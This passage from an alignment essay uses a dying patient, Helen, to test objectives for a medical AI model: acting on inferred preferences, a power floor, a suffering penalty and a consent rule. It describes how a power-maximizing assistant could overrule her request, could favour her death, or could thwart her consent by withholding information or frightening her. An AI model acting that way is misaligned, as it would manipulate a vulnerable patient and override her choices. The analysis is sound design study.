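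There is now a danger that the assistant will trust its own guess over Helen's words. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. That is true of a patient who says "sleep" and means "relief". But if the assistant were wrongly confident that Helen meant relief, it would withhold a request she had thought through. The assistant also needs to know more than her general preferences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes a person's preferences from her present condition, which helps determine whether help is appropriate now. If Helen became delirious, the assistant might still know what she used to want but be unable to treat her latest request as a decision.

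### Power as a floor

An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests using power as a limit instead. The assistant would help its user, perhaps through an assistance game, but only by actions that do not reduce human power in the long run. In one version, it may take an action only if the expected long-term cost is no higher than if people kept their present power forever. This limit could stop an assistant from helping one person gain control over everyone else, while still letting it respond to ordinary wishes.

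The floor works badly for someone who is dying. With γᵣ = 0.99, a cost of 1/4 a day forever adds up to 25. If death also lasts forever, even ten awake days followed by death cost about 93, so the floor would forbid every action, including dimming the lights. If death ends the model, every future in the earlier table costs less than 25, so the floor would permit all of them, even immediate death. According to the paper, some power constraints may be impossible to satisfy, and this one is impossible for Helen if death counts as a lasting loss.

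If the model included many people, small gains to others could offset Helen's loss, and the assistant would then allow her sedation. But it would do so because other people had become more powerful, regardless of whether she had agreed.

### A cost for suffering

If the assistant also penalized each day of choking, relief could outweigh lost goals. An awake day carries a penalty of 1/4 and a sedated day a penalty of 1, so the assistant would choose sedation once the added penalty for choking exceeded 3/4.

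Unfortunately, the same change also makes the assistant prefer killing Helen to leaving her awake and choking. With an added penalty of 1, ten days awake and choking carry a total penalty of 22.5 over the 20-day model, while deep sedation and immediate death each carry 20, so the assistant would be indifferent between sedating Helen and killing her. Designers could add a further penalty for being dead, but they would then be deciding how much a day of unconscious life is worth. Sulmasy and Arima disagree about that, and Helen may have her own view.

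The assistant would also need a measure of suffering. If it used a bedside discomfort scale, it could improve Helen's score with a muscle relaxant without relieving her suffering. Her own report is a better guide while she is awake, but she can't give one under deep sedation.

### Making informed consent decisive

The most direct fix is to stop basing the decision on the score. If Helen understands what she would lose under deep sedation, has heard about lighter sedation and freely asks for deep sedation, the assistant passes on her request regardless of how sedation would affect her power. Her doctors still decide whether sedation is medically appropriate.

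This distinguishes a patient who has repeated her request on three mornings from one who asked an hour after her son mentioned the hospital bill, although both would lose the same number of goals. It also fits the different idea of empowerment in *Who's in Charge?*, which centers on acting in line with one's own values and holds that people have to discover those values for themselves. A patient can be empowered in this sense by choosing something that leaves her with fewer options.

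But an assistant that still maximized power in everything else would have a reason to prevent valid consent. It could not tell Helen that sedation is available, describe it in frightening terms, or keep raising doubts about whether she understood. So someone else has to judge her consent, and the assistant's explanations of treatment must not depend on how her choice would affect its score. A nurse could check both by asking Helen what she has been told.

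Consent also cannot guide the assistant when a patient is unable to give it. If Helen were delirious and had left no directive, a strict consent rule would block any request for sedation, even if she was plainly suffering. An exception for her best interests would let her doctors relieve her, but the assistant would then have to judge those interests, and if it did so by counting the goals she could attain, the result would again weigh against sedation. It would be safer for the assistant to call the doctor and leave that judgment to people.
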